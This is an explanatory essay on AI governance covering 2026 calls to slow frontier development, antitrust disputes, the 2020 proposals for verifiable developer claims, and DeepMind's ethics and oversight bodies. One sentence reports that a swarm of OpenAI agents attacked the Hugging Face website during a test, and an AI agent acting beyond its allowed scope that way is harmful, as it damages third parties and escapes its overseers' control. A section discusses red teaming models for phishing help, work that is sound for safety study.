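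OpenAI repeated the promise in milder terms in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which described a clause about helping other organisations to advance safety "instead of racing with them". The principles it published in April 2026 omit the promise, according to Euronews (2026). The original Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by the promise.

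### The calls to slow down

In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the model's terms, Anthropic was no longer willing to accept *b*, the payoff for being careful alone.

In July, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

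In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face during a test. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But by 2026 he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

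Under Amodei's plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

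This is the gradual reciprocity that the 2019 paper recommended. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than losing several months, so Altman's reply is weak evidence of whether rivals would match a larger one. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Elon Musk, who wrote only "Dario is right", had endorsed the whole plan.

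On 29 September several leading companies signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to meet regularly, set safety standards, and use internal controls and outside auditors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". The lack of formal enforcement makes it closer to the chemical industry's programme than to the nuclear one.

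Anthropic then took a more expensive step alone, announcing in November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also stopped using each new model for research on more capable successors during the first 14 days after training, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which gives a rough idea of how much further Anthropic would go if its rivals had to do the same.

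The delay is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the model, because Anthropic slowed down without a promise from anyone. One explanation is that companies have motives other than profit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that good conduct benefits a company. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, the labour market makes it more advantageous to be the only careful company. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes others to race as well.

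Google's conduct shows how hard it is to say who has defected. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's call in September, yet Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google had not promised to release fewer, so it broke no agreement, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would still notice the releases.

By the end of November the labs were asking for laws. Amodei wrote that legislation was the only way to make every company comply. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Each lab would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. There were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report.

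Suspicions about motives changed along with the approach. In 2019 a sceptic could have said OpenAI preferred self-regulation because it was lenient. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, later accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that large labs could absorb the fixed costs of his proposed rules while smaller firms could not. Both suspicions are reasonable, because a company's interest in regulation depends on its position in the market. A regulator could reduce the burden on smaller firms by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable systems, though small models that anyone can download and alter also carry risks.

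### Antitrust law

Antitrust law stops rivals from agreeing to compete less, for instance by fixing prices. Askell and colleagues knew this could be an obstacle. They wanted joint research to comply with the law, and mentioned that Cullen O'Keefe was working on a lawful form of industry self-regulation. They added that companies could agree on a level of safety work and still compete in research and development. Amodei's second step goes further because limiting the pace of progress restricts competition in research itself.

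On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their central claim, that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Brief public replies to an essay are weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but the model predicts that companies will avoid doing so. If a court accepted the plaintiffs' argument in full, cooperation would depend almost entirely on legislation.

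Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the title indicates, the administration saw this as an attempt to keep out competitors. Law360 reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, told an audience he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and antitrust exemptions at once. The two requests are consistent if the companies face a collective action problem, because each would bind rivals who might otherwise defect, but a cartel would also make both requests.

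Less drastic kinds of cooperation may not need an exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of legal protection and oversight. His argument applies better to the joint research that Askell and colleagues proposed than to an agreement to slow down. American permission would also not settle the matter abroad, since companies have nobody to ask for a similar waiver in Europe, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

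### Rivals outside the agreement

An agreement among American labs would put them collectively in the position of the careful company in the model, since Chinese developers could defect or never join. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which limits how long they could slow down without losing the lead. He wants to keep restricting exports to China while seeking an agreement with it, but restrictions meant to preserve the American lead also give China a reason for distrust.

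Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the proposed slowdown at first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Both sides were concerned with their relative position. Askell and colleagues had listed an unwarranted focus on relative gains among the misconceptions that make cooperation harder, but for two military rivals the focus may be warranted. The White House has since arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which lets the two governments exchange warnings but does not slow down either country's labs.

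## How could outsiders verify a developer's claims?

By 2019 more than 80 organisations had adopted ethical principles for AI. The principles were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them. Some critics called them "ethics washing". The lack of evidence also made it harder for competitors to cooperate, because they had little reason to trust assurances that nobody could check.

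*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ten ways to make developers' claims easier to check. It compared AI with aviation, where passengers trust the laws, technologies and institutions that have grown up around flying rather than a manufacturer's advertised commitment to safety. Recent crashes had shown that even these safeguards can fail.

### Claims that evidence can refute

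The proposals concern verifiable claims, which Brundage and colleagues defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. Such a claim has to be precise, but it doesn't have to be provable with certainty. For example, a promise to follow stated rules for handling data is easier to check than a promise to act in society's interests.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", a 2020 report, drew on a method called claims, arguments and evidence, which engineers use in the nuclear, aviation and defence industries. An engineer starts with a main claim, such as that a power plant is safe, and divides it into smaller, testable claims. The engineer then gives evidence for each one and explains why the evidence supports it. This lets a regulator see where the case is weak, for example if the test records are genuine but the tests don't resemble real operation.

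The project began in April 2019 with a San Francisco workshop of 35 people from universities, companies and civil society. Fewer than a third were women, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that people of colour, people with disabilities and people on low incomes were also poorly represented. They had planned to write about trust in AI generally, but narrowed the subject after reviewers commented on drafts. They concentrated on proposals they had the expertise to assess, so the ten chosen are not a ranking of every possible method.

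The finished report had 59 authors. Ten gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and others worked at Google, Intel, the Partnership on AI, research institutes and universities. According to a note on the first page, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with everything in the report, except for the five lead authors. Three of those five did at least some of the work while at OpenAI, so a developer's employees helped decide what outsiders should ask of developers.

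### Institutions

Of the four proposals about people and their incentives, the broadest is the third-party audit. Developers have good reasons to keep some information private, including trade secrets, personal data and details that would help criminals, but secrecy also lets them avoid scrutiny. An independent auditor can examine the material in confidence and report whether a claim is accurate, such as one about privacy or safety testing. In 2020 nobody had established techniques for auditing AI systems, so Brundage and colleagues asked only for a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits.

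If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose next year's contract over an unfavourable report. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that companies prefer financial auditors with a reputation for credibility. However, a lenient auditor loses that reputation only after something has visibly gone wrong. Brundage and colleagues also considered licensing AI auditors, but were unsure that this would work in such a varied field. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a shorter version of that work for the journal Science, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) added that audits build trust only if auditors have strong incentives to report accurately and failing an audit has real consequences.

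Red teaming supports a developer's claim that it has looked for ways its system could be misused. A red team imitates attackers to find weaknesses. Some companies already had such teams in 2020, but few had staff with experience of attacking machine-learning systems. Brundage and colleagues wanted companies to share their methods and perhaps form a shared red team that smaller developers could also use. They recognised that a group that always tested the same way could give everyone a false sense of security.

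A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but not that none remains. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that developers who choose their own red-teamers may capture the process or choose too narrow a range of experts. According to *Security practices in AI development* (2025), the results depend heavily on who does the testing, and red teaming can become "security theater", in which a company acknowledges a danger and points to work already under way. A company can answer this accusation more easily if outsiders can read the attacks and the results, as they could with the data Anthropic published in 2022, than if it says only that it held an exercise.

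Sharing work between competitors also raises antitrust problems. Brundage and colleagues noted that American courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence for restricting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had called price competition unsafe. The customers who sued Anthropic and its rivals in 2026 relied on similar reasoning. Avin and colleagues suggested avoiding this problem by having an independent third party carry out red teaming.

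A bias or safety bounty pays anyone who finds flaws in a system. Software companies had already paid many millions of dollars for reports of security bugs. A bounty supports a developer's claim that its system has survived outside scrutiny. Without bounties, academics and journalists had found many of the known biases with little help from the companies. One academic team had discovered racial bias in a healthcare algorithm that affected millions of patients.

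An unclaimed bounty proves little, because the reward may be too small or too few people may have the skills to earn it. Bounty hunters may also have to work through an API, and it is unclear how much this hinders them, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Even when somebody finds a bias, the developer may not know how to remove it. Brundage and colleagues thought paying for the discovery could still be worthwhile, because users benefit from an accurate warning.

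The last institutional proposal was for developers to share incidents, meaning cases in which an AI system behaved unexpectedly and caused or could have caused harm. Regular reports are evidence that a company notices and admits its failures, though not that it has admitted them all. But the company bears the embarrassment alone, while its competitors benefit from what it learned. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted a neutral body to collect reports under confidentiality agreements and remove the companies' names.

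### Software

An audit trail is a record of how a developer designed, trained, tested and ran a system, like an airliner's flight recorder. It supports claims about what the developer did and when. AI had no agreed standard for what to record, so Brundage and colleagues asked standards bodies to write one for safety-critical uses and publish it free of charge. Even a complete record can describe inadequate tests. A developer that keeps its own record also has to show that it has not altered or omitted anything.

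Interpretability research tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs. It could support a bank's claim that its lending model does not use an applicant's sex, even indirectly. A good explanation has to make sense to the reader and be faithful to what the model does. Faithfulness is hard to test because researchers would already need to know how the model works. Brundage and colleagues warned that a clear but misleading explanation could create unjustified trust.

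Privacy-preserving machine learning supports claims about the protection of personal data. It includes several techniques:

- Federated learning trains a model across many users' devices, which send back updates to the model but not the raw data.
- Differential privacy adds random noise to hide each person's contribution.
- Encrypted computation lets a model process data that its operator cannot read.

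A survey can show how noise protects people without ruining the statistics. Each person tosses a coin before answering an embarrassing yes-or-no question. Those who get heads answer truthfully, while those who get tails toss again and answer according to the second toss. If a share *p* of people would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. A researcher who counts 40% can therefore estimate *p* at 30%, but cannot tell whether any particular yes was true.

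Differential privacy offers narrower protection than what many people mean by privacy. It makes it hard to discover whether a person's record was in a dataset, but people can still apply the general findings to that person. If a study links smoking to high medical costs, an insurer can charge a smoker more whether or not he took part. With federated learning, the finished model may have memorised some of the raw data. Developers can combine the techniques, but this reduces accuracy or takes more computing time.

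### Hardware

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects its contents even if an intruder has gained access to the rest. iPhones keep face-recognition data in one. Remote attestation lets a computer use a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running, and a distant customer can check the signature. Together these methods could support a claim that a service is running the advertised model, or that a model's weights never leave a particular chip, but they do not show whether the model is safe.

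In one experiment, training an image-recognition model inside an enclave on an ordinary processor took about 5% longer and reduced the model's accuracy from 92.4% to 90.8%. But developers of the largest models increasingly used specialised chips without enclaves, and adding security features to every new design could be expensive. Researchers had also found ways to defeat some enclaves.

Measuring computing power can help outsiders check a developer's claims about the resources behind a project. Developers often published such figures but had no standard way to calculate them. A simple count of operations can mislead, because a calculation with 8-bit numbers needs much less hardware than one with 64-bit numbers. Brundage and colleagues asked at least one lab to account for a single project's computing power in great detail. An auditor could compare such figures with the lab's total capacity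 and ask what the remaining computers were doing.

Chips suit this kind of accounting because inspectors can count them, whereas anyone who has code or weights can copy them almost for free. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues also discussed hardware as a possible basis for arms control, although they stressed that the idea was exploratory. Counting computing operations can show that a developer trained a large system, but not what the system does.

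Academics also need computing power to repeat companies' experiments and search large models for faults. Brundage and colleagues wanted governments to provide much more of it, because company donations depend on how well the companies are doing commercially. EleutherAI soon faced this obstacle when it struggled to find enough hardware to reproduce GPT-3. But hardware is not enough if the developer withholds other essentials, such as GPT-3's training data.

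### Checking a claim about phishing

Suppose a developer announces that it tested a new language model for phishing before release, and that the model almost never helped. The developer is claiming that it ran the tests on the model it later released, that the tests were hard enough, and that it reported all the results.

An audit trail would record the dates, the model version, the testers' prompts and the model's replies. An auditor could compare these records with the announcement and repeat some of the tests, without publishing prompts that criminals could use. Remote attestation could show that customers are using the version named in the records. Detailed figures on computing use might reveal extensive training after the tests, but would probably miss a small amount, which can also change a model's behaviour.

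The red team would provide the main evidence about how readily the model helps. Suppose its members make 500 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *r*, the chance of this is (1 − *r*)⁵⁰⁰, which is 5% when *r* is about 0.6%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 0.6%. At that rate, a million attempts would still succeed about 6,000 times. The calculation also assumes that criminals will use the same kinds of prompts as the testers, but in practice they will keep looking for one that works.

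A bounty could attract testers with different ideas. Academics with enough computing power could run more tests, and encrypted computation might let them do so without receiving the weights. Interpretability methods might show whether the model recognises a scam or only refuses certain words. After release, incident reports could reveal whether criminals had succeeded anyway, although victims seldom know which model wrote an email.

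Together, this evidence could support the claim that the model resisted a particular set of attacks. It is not enough to establish that releasing the model was responsible, which also depends on the model's benefits, what criminals could already do without it, and how much risk people are willing to accept.

### The limits of verification

Brundage and colleagues accepted that narrow claims are easier to verify than the general ones that usually matter more to the public. A developer could exploit this by publishing impressive evidence about minor points. People also don't always act on evidence. Many consumers say they care about privacy but choose products for convenience. Even when somebody proves a claim false, the people it harmed may not have the power to make the developer change course. Brundage and colleagues therefore thought regulation was necessary, both to make developers provide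 evidence and to restrict some uses of AI.

Haydn Belfield of CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, was one of the report's lead authors. When CSER announced the report, he said almost all AI developers wanted to act responsibly, but it had been unclear what they could concretely do. This implies that developers mainly lacked methods, but the history of the proposals suggests that incentives were at least as large an obstacle.

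### What became of the proposals

Avin and colleagues kept the seven institutional and software proposals in their Science article but left out the three on hardware. Several of the seven have since become more common. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) found that large companies were increasingly offering bounties for flaws in AI. OpenAI now has a network of outside red-teamers, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cites the 2020 report.

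| Proposal | Later developments |
|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Brundage now directs a non-profit that promotes them; Illinois passed a law in 2026 that makes them compulsory for the largest developers from 2028 |
| Bias and safety bounties | Twitter offered one in 2021 for bias in its image-cropping software; Queer in AI ran one in 2023; Google and Microsoft had AI bug bounties by 2023 |
| Incident sharing | The AI Incident Database reached entry number 1,618 in July 2026 |
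| Audit trails | The European Commission included them in its draft AI law in 2021 |

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, but Illinois had already passed a law requiring independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the strictest duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. From January 2028 these companies must publish a safety framework, and an independent auditor must check every year whether they comply with it. The state will receive the full report and the public a redacted summary. New York's law required only a single audit, when a developer became large enough to qualify, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation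 bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

This is close to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind, since a company makes specific public claims and an outsider checks them. However, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including cybersecurity and incident response, but a company that promises little on each will pass more easily.

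The developer also hires its own auditor. Officials may be able to spot a lenient audit because the state sees the full reports. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and less for a larger one.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, answered that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. So companies could find auditors, but two auditors might still reach different verdicts on the same company. Lawmakers postponed the audits from 2027 to 2028, which leaves some time to develop common methods.

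Incident sharing has produced a large public record, but not the one its supporters wanted. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, with help from the Partnership on AI. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that recorded incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. These numbers do not measure how much harm AI causes, because the database relies mainly on media reports. Its editors added 148 entries between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the cluster partly reflects his decision to search back through local news coverage in Kosovo.

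The database was supposed to be one of many, with companies and governments also collecting and sharing incidents. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says this has not happened as he hoped and attributes companies' reluctance largely to lawsuits. A company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt somebody may have to give it to the victim's lawyers. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while plaintiffs in about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome.

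In 2020 Brundage and colleagues were worried mainly about companies' reputations, so they proposed anonymous reports. Anonymity in a shared database does not protect a company if a court can order it to hand over its own files. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That could make products safer, but outsiders would learn nothing from it.

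He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they have decades of experience coordinating information about software vulnerabilities. Illinois will go further in 2028 by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A legal duty puts a company that reports at less of a disadvantage, since competitors covered by the law must report too. But McGregor notes that existing laws in California and the European Union cover only the most serious cases, and that governments do not yet have the systems to collect and analyse incident reports on a large scale.

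## What became of DeepMind Ethics and Society?

DeepMind had tried outside scrutiny before OpenAI's staff wrote about verification. DeepMind Ethics & Society opened on 3 October 2017 under Sean Legassick, a technology consultant, and Verity Harding, who had worked on public policy for Google in Europe. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) said the unit aimed to help technologists apply ethics in their work and to help society foresee and steer the effects of AI.

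According to *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*, an article from the time of the launch, the unit had about eight staff and planned to have around 25 within a year. It also had six unpaid outside fellows, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate expert Christiana Figueres. It would study six themes:

- privacy, transparency and fairness
- economic effects
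- governance and accountability
- managing the risks of AI
- morality and values
- using AI to address the world's problems

Five principles committed the unit to research that was socially beneficial, rigorous, open, interdisciplinary and inclusive.

The press compared the unit with the internal ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. That board first convened in early 2016, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), and its membership was still secret. The new unit worked in public and named its advisers, but the launch announcement gave it no power to stop a project.

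DeepMind had also just been through a dispute over medical records. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the personal data of around 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used the data to test Streams, an app that warns doctors and nurses about acute kidney injury. The hospital had not adequately informed the patients, according to the regulator's statement in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017). The ruling was against the hospital, which was legally responsible for the data, although some news reports implied that DeepMind had broken the rules. Streams did not use AI at the time and displayed alerts from a standard National Health Service formula.

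AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017) reports that the unit had been in development for 18 months. DeepMind must therefore have started planning it more than a year before the ruling, although critics thought the timing of the launch was suspicious.

DeepMind promised to protect the unit's independence by being open about funding, taking advice from the fellows, and publishing its research. None of these safeguards changed who paid the staff. Openness about funding let readers see whose money it was, but it didn't stop the funder from closing the unit. The fellows had no salary to lose, but they could only advise, and one of them, James Manyika, later became a senior executive at Google. The commitment to publish lasted longest. DeepMind's ethics researchers published two of their best-known papers in academic journals in 2020 and released their classification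 of the harms of language models a year later. It is unclear how much the fellows influenced any of this work.

### The health reviewers

DeepMind had given outsiders more freedom in its health business. When it founded DeepMind Health in February 2016, it announced a panel of independent reviewers who did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements and could commission their own experts at DeepMind's expense. DeepMind asked only that they publish an annual report. The reviewers obtained a legal opinion on the Royal Free agreement and had specialists test the security of DeepMind's systems.

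The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) also described the limits of the arrangement. The reviewers had worked unpaid to show their independence, but agreed on a fee of £6,157 a year as their workload grew. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members, and the company asked for at least five working days' notice of anything the reviewers published outside their annual report.

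In June 2018 DeepMind Health's independent reviewers asked whether it could keep its promises if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told it to break them, and how much a new chief executive could change. The law and the hospitals' contracts would still apply, but many of DeepMind's commitments went further than the law required, so the reviewers recommended finding ways to make those commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by Alphabet. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, welcomed the panel's "robust challenges" on DeepMind's behalf.

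Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) promised that hospitals would keep strict control of patient data, but did not mention the review panel. DeepMind then confirmed that it would scrap the panel, at least in its existing form. It said the panel focused on Britain and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*.

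The explanation is plausible, since the panel had been scrutinising work with British hospitals. But DeepMind could have added reviewers from other countries, and the panel had already written 12 principles that it said should apply worldwide. The regulator said it expected the measures from its audits to remain in place. The legal safeguards therefore outlasted the voluntary ones, as the reviewers had feared. Voluntary arrangements work only while the company is willing to accept them, but the University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, an account by someone who had worked with the panel, describes them as valuable because they can push a company beyond the legal minimum.

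### Whose values an AI should follow

Iason Gabriel's paper "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020) belongs to the unit's theme of morality and values. Alignment means making an AI system act as people want it to, or as it should. Gabriel divided the problem into a technical question, how to make a system reliably pursue a goal, and a moral one, which goal to give it. He argued that researchers cannot leave the moral question until the technical one is settled, because the method affects which values they can build in. For example, a system that learns by maximising a numerical reward suits a moral theory that adds up good and bad consequences better than one that forbids certain acts whatever the benefit.

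He then distinguished several things that people might mean by an aligned AI. Each has its own difficulty.

| What the AI follows | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions | Literal obedience can be disastrous, as it was for King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold |
| What the user meant | The AI needs a great deal of background knowledge, and the user may mean harm |
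| The preferences the user's behaviour reveals | People act out of habit, addiction and error |
| What the user would want if rational and well informed | This is hard to work out, and an informed person can still want to hurt others |
| The user's interests | People disagree about what makes a life go well, and one person's interests can conflict with another's |
| Moral values | Somebody has to decide whose values count |

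Gabriel favoured principles that combined these elements. For instance, an assistant could usually do what its user meant, within limits that protected the user and other people.

That left the question of who should choose the principles. Gabriel looked for principles that people could accept as fair despite their moral disagreements. He did not want developers to search for the one true morality and build it into their systems, because even if they found it, billions of people would reasonably disagree, and developers would be using a powerful technology to impose it on them. He discussed three ways of finding fair principles.

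One approach was to look for principles that people already share, even if they support them for different reasons. The American philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. For example, a Christian may oppose torture because God made every person, while an atheist may oppose it because it causes suffering. Gabriel thought human rights might provide such a consensus for AI, although people disagree about what some rights require and whether the idea of human rights is too Western.

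Another was Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people imagine choosing the rules for AI without knowing what their wealth, nationality or religion will be, so they cannot favour their own group. Gabriel suggested that people in this position would want AI to be safe and under human control, and would care about what it did for the worst-off.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind later tested part of this idea in "Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice" (2023). Participants in a group game chose the rule an AI assistant would follow when helping group members. Those who did not know their position in the group were more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst-off member first. This supports Gabriel's guess, but a game with small stakes is weak evidence of what people would accept from an AI that affected their jobs or government.

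His last suggestion was to ask people what they actually want and combine the answers, through voting or public discussion. This respects real opinions, but it may not produce a result. Suppose three people rank three rules for an AI:

- Ana prefers A to B, and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C, and C to A.
- Carla prefers C to A, and A to B.

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever rule they adopt, a majority would prefer another. Somebody also has to decide who gets a vote, and whether anyone speaks for children, animals or future generations.

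A serious objection to Gabriel's approach is that people who disagree about values also disagree about what makes a procedure fair. A majority might vote for an AI that reports religious minorities to the police, but a human rights standard would forbid it. Choosing between the two methods is a moral decision, and a developer that makes it alone has the power Gabriel wanted to take away from developers. He could answer that no procedure is neutral, but an imperfect public one is better than leaving the choice to a company's engineers. This is a good argument for involving the public, but Gabriel did not explain in the paper how anyone could make a company do so.

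### Decolonial AI

"Decolonial AI" (2020), by Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac of DeepMind and Marie-Therese Png of Oxford, focuses more on power than on agreement. It uses the idea of coloniality, meaning colonial patterns of power that outlasted colonial rule. For example, wealthy countries may still extract labour and resources from poorer ones and treat their own knowledge as universal. Mohamed, Png and Isaac argued that AI developers could anticipate harm by looking for these patterns in their own work.

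They described three kinds of harm. In algorithmic oppression, automated decisions put one group at a disadvantage, as when software for police or courts treats Black people as more dangerous. Algorithmic exploitation includes paying people poorly to label training data and trying out products where the public has less protection. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, for instance, worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya. In algorithmic dispossession, a few countries and companies gain control over a technology that affects everyone. Wealthy countries write most of the rules for AI, and outsiders often design the projects meant to help poorer countries.

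Mohamed, Png and Isaac proposed three responses. AI researchers should question their field's assumptions as part of their technical work, for example by asking who defined "fair" before measuring fairness. They should also practise what the paper calls reverse tutelage, in which people at the centre of the field learn from those at its margins. Finally, they should support communities that can build and criticise AI for themselves, such as the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation that Mohamed helped to found.

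The paper's main strength is its attention to people whom a developer's tests usually miss. An engineer who checks whether a product works for its customers may never think about the workers who labelled the data. But all three proposals leave the ownership of the technology unchanged. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang had raised this problem in "Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor" (2012), arguing that decolonisation means returning land to Indigenous peoples, and that using the word for other social improvements lets people feel better without giving anything up. In AI, a developer can listen to a community's objections to a product, learn from them and still launch it. Mohamed, Png and Isaac were addressing researchers, who cannot redistribute a company's shares or rewrite national law but can decide what to study and whom to work with. The advice is therefore still useful to them, even if it falls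 short of decolonisation.

### The attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders also tried to change who controlled the technology, but had little success. In December 2019 Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who had spoken for the ethics unit in the press, announced he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google.

In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had rejected DeepMind's attempts to gain more autonomy. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders had considered a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they did not think a single company should control such powerful AI. Demis Hassabis reportedly told staff in a video call that April that the negotiations were over, and that an ethics board mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its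 uses.

This account relies on unnamed people who knew about the plans and the call. It is specific and fits what happened later, but outsiders cannot check what Google offered or why the talks failed. It is also unclear whether the board of executives was the one Google had promised in 2014 or a replacement. Sebastian Mallaby's recent history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, has a named source, Hassabis, who spoke with him for more than thirty hours, according to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works. But Hassabis was on one side of the negotiations, so his memories also need checking against Google's account.

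DeepMind's later loss of independence is publicly documented. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, to speed up its work. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as an effort to keep from falling behind in the AI race. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). A Google spokesperson called this an expanded role. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) anonymously that the rest of Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. Their view is plausible, but three people are too few to represent the workforce.

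### Where the ethics work went

The end of DeepMind Ethics & Society is much harder to date than its beginning. DeepMind's undated *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful* still described it as a team of ethicists and policy researchers who worked closely with the AI researchers. Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), an entry in an online directory, now lists the project as "put to rest" but gives no closing date. It is weak evidence because it also gives the wrong founding year.

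Other teams continued the work. By the end of 2023, a Responsibility and Safety Council inside Google DeepMind was handling ethical reviews of Gemini, Google's most advanced model, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which cites a technical paper on the model. An internal council can influence a product before launch more directly than a journal article can, but the public learns less from it unless the company publishes the council's decisions.

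By 2026 Google DeepMind also had an AI responsibility team of about 90 people, compared with the 25 the ethics unit had hoped for. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect their users. In late August it emerged that Google was moving the team to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported concerns inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to identify dangers in new models.

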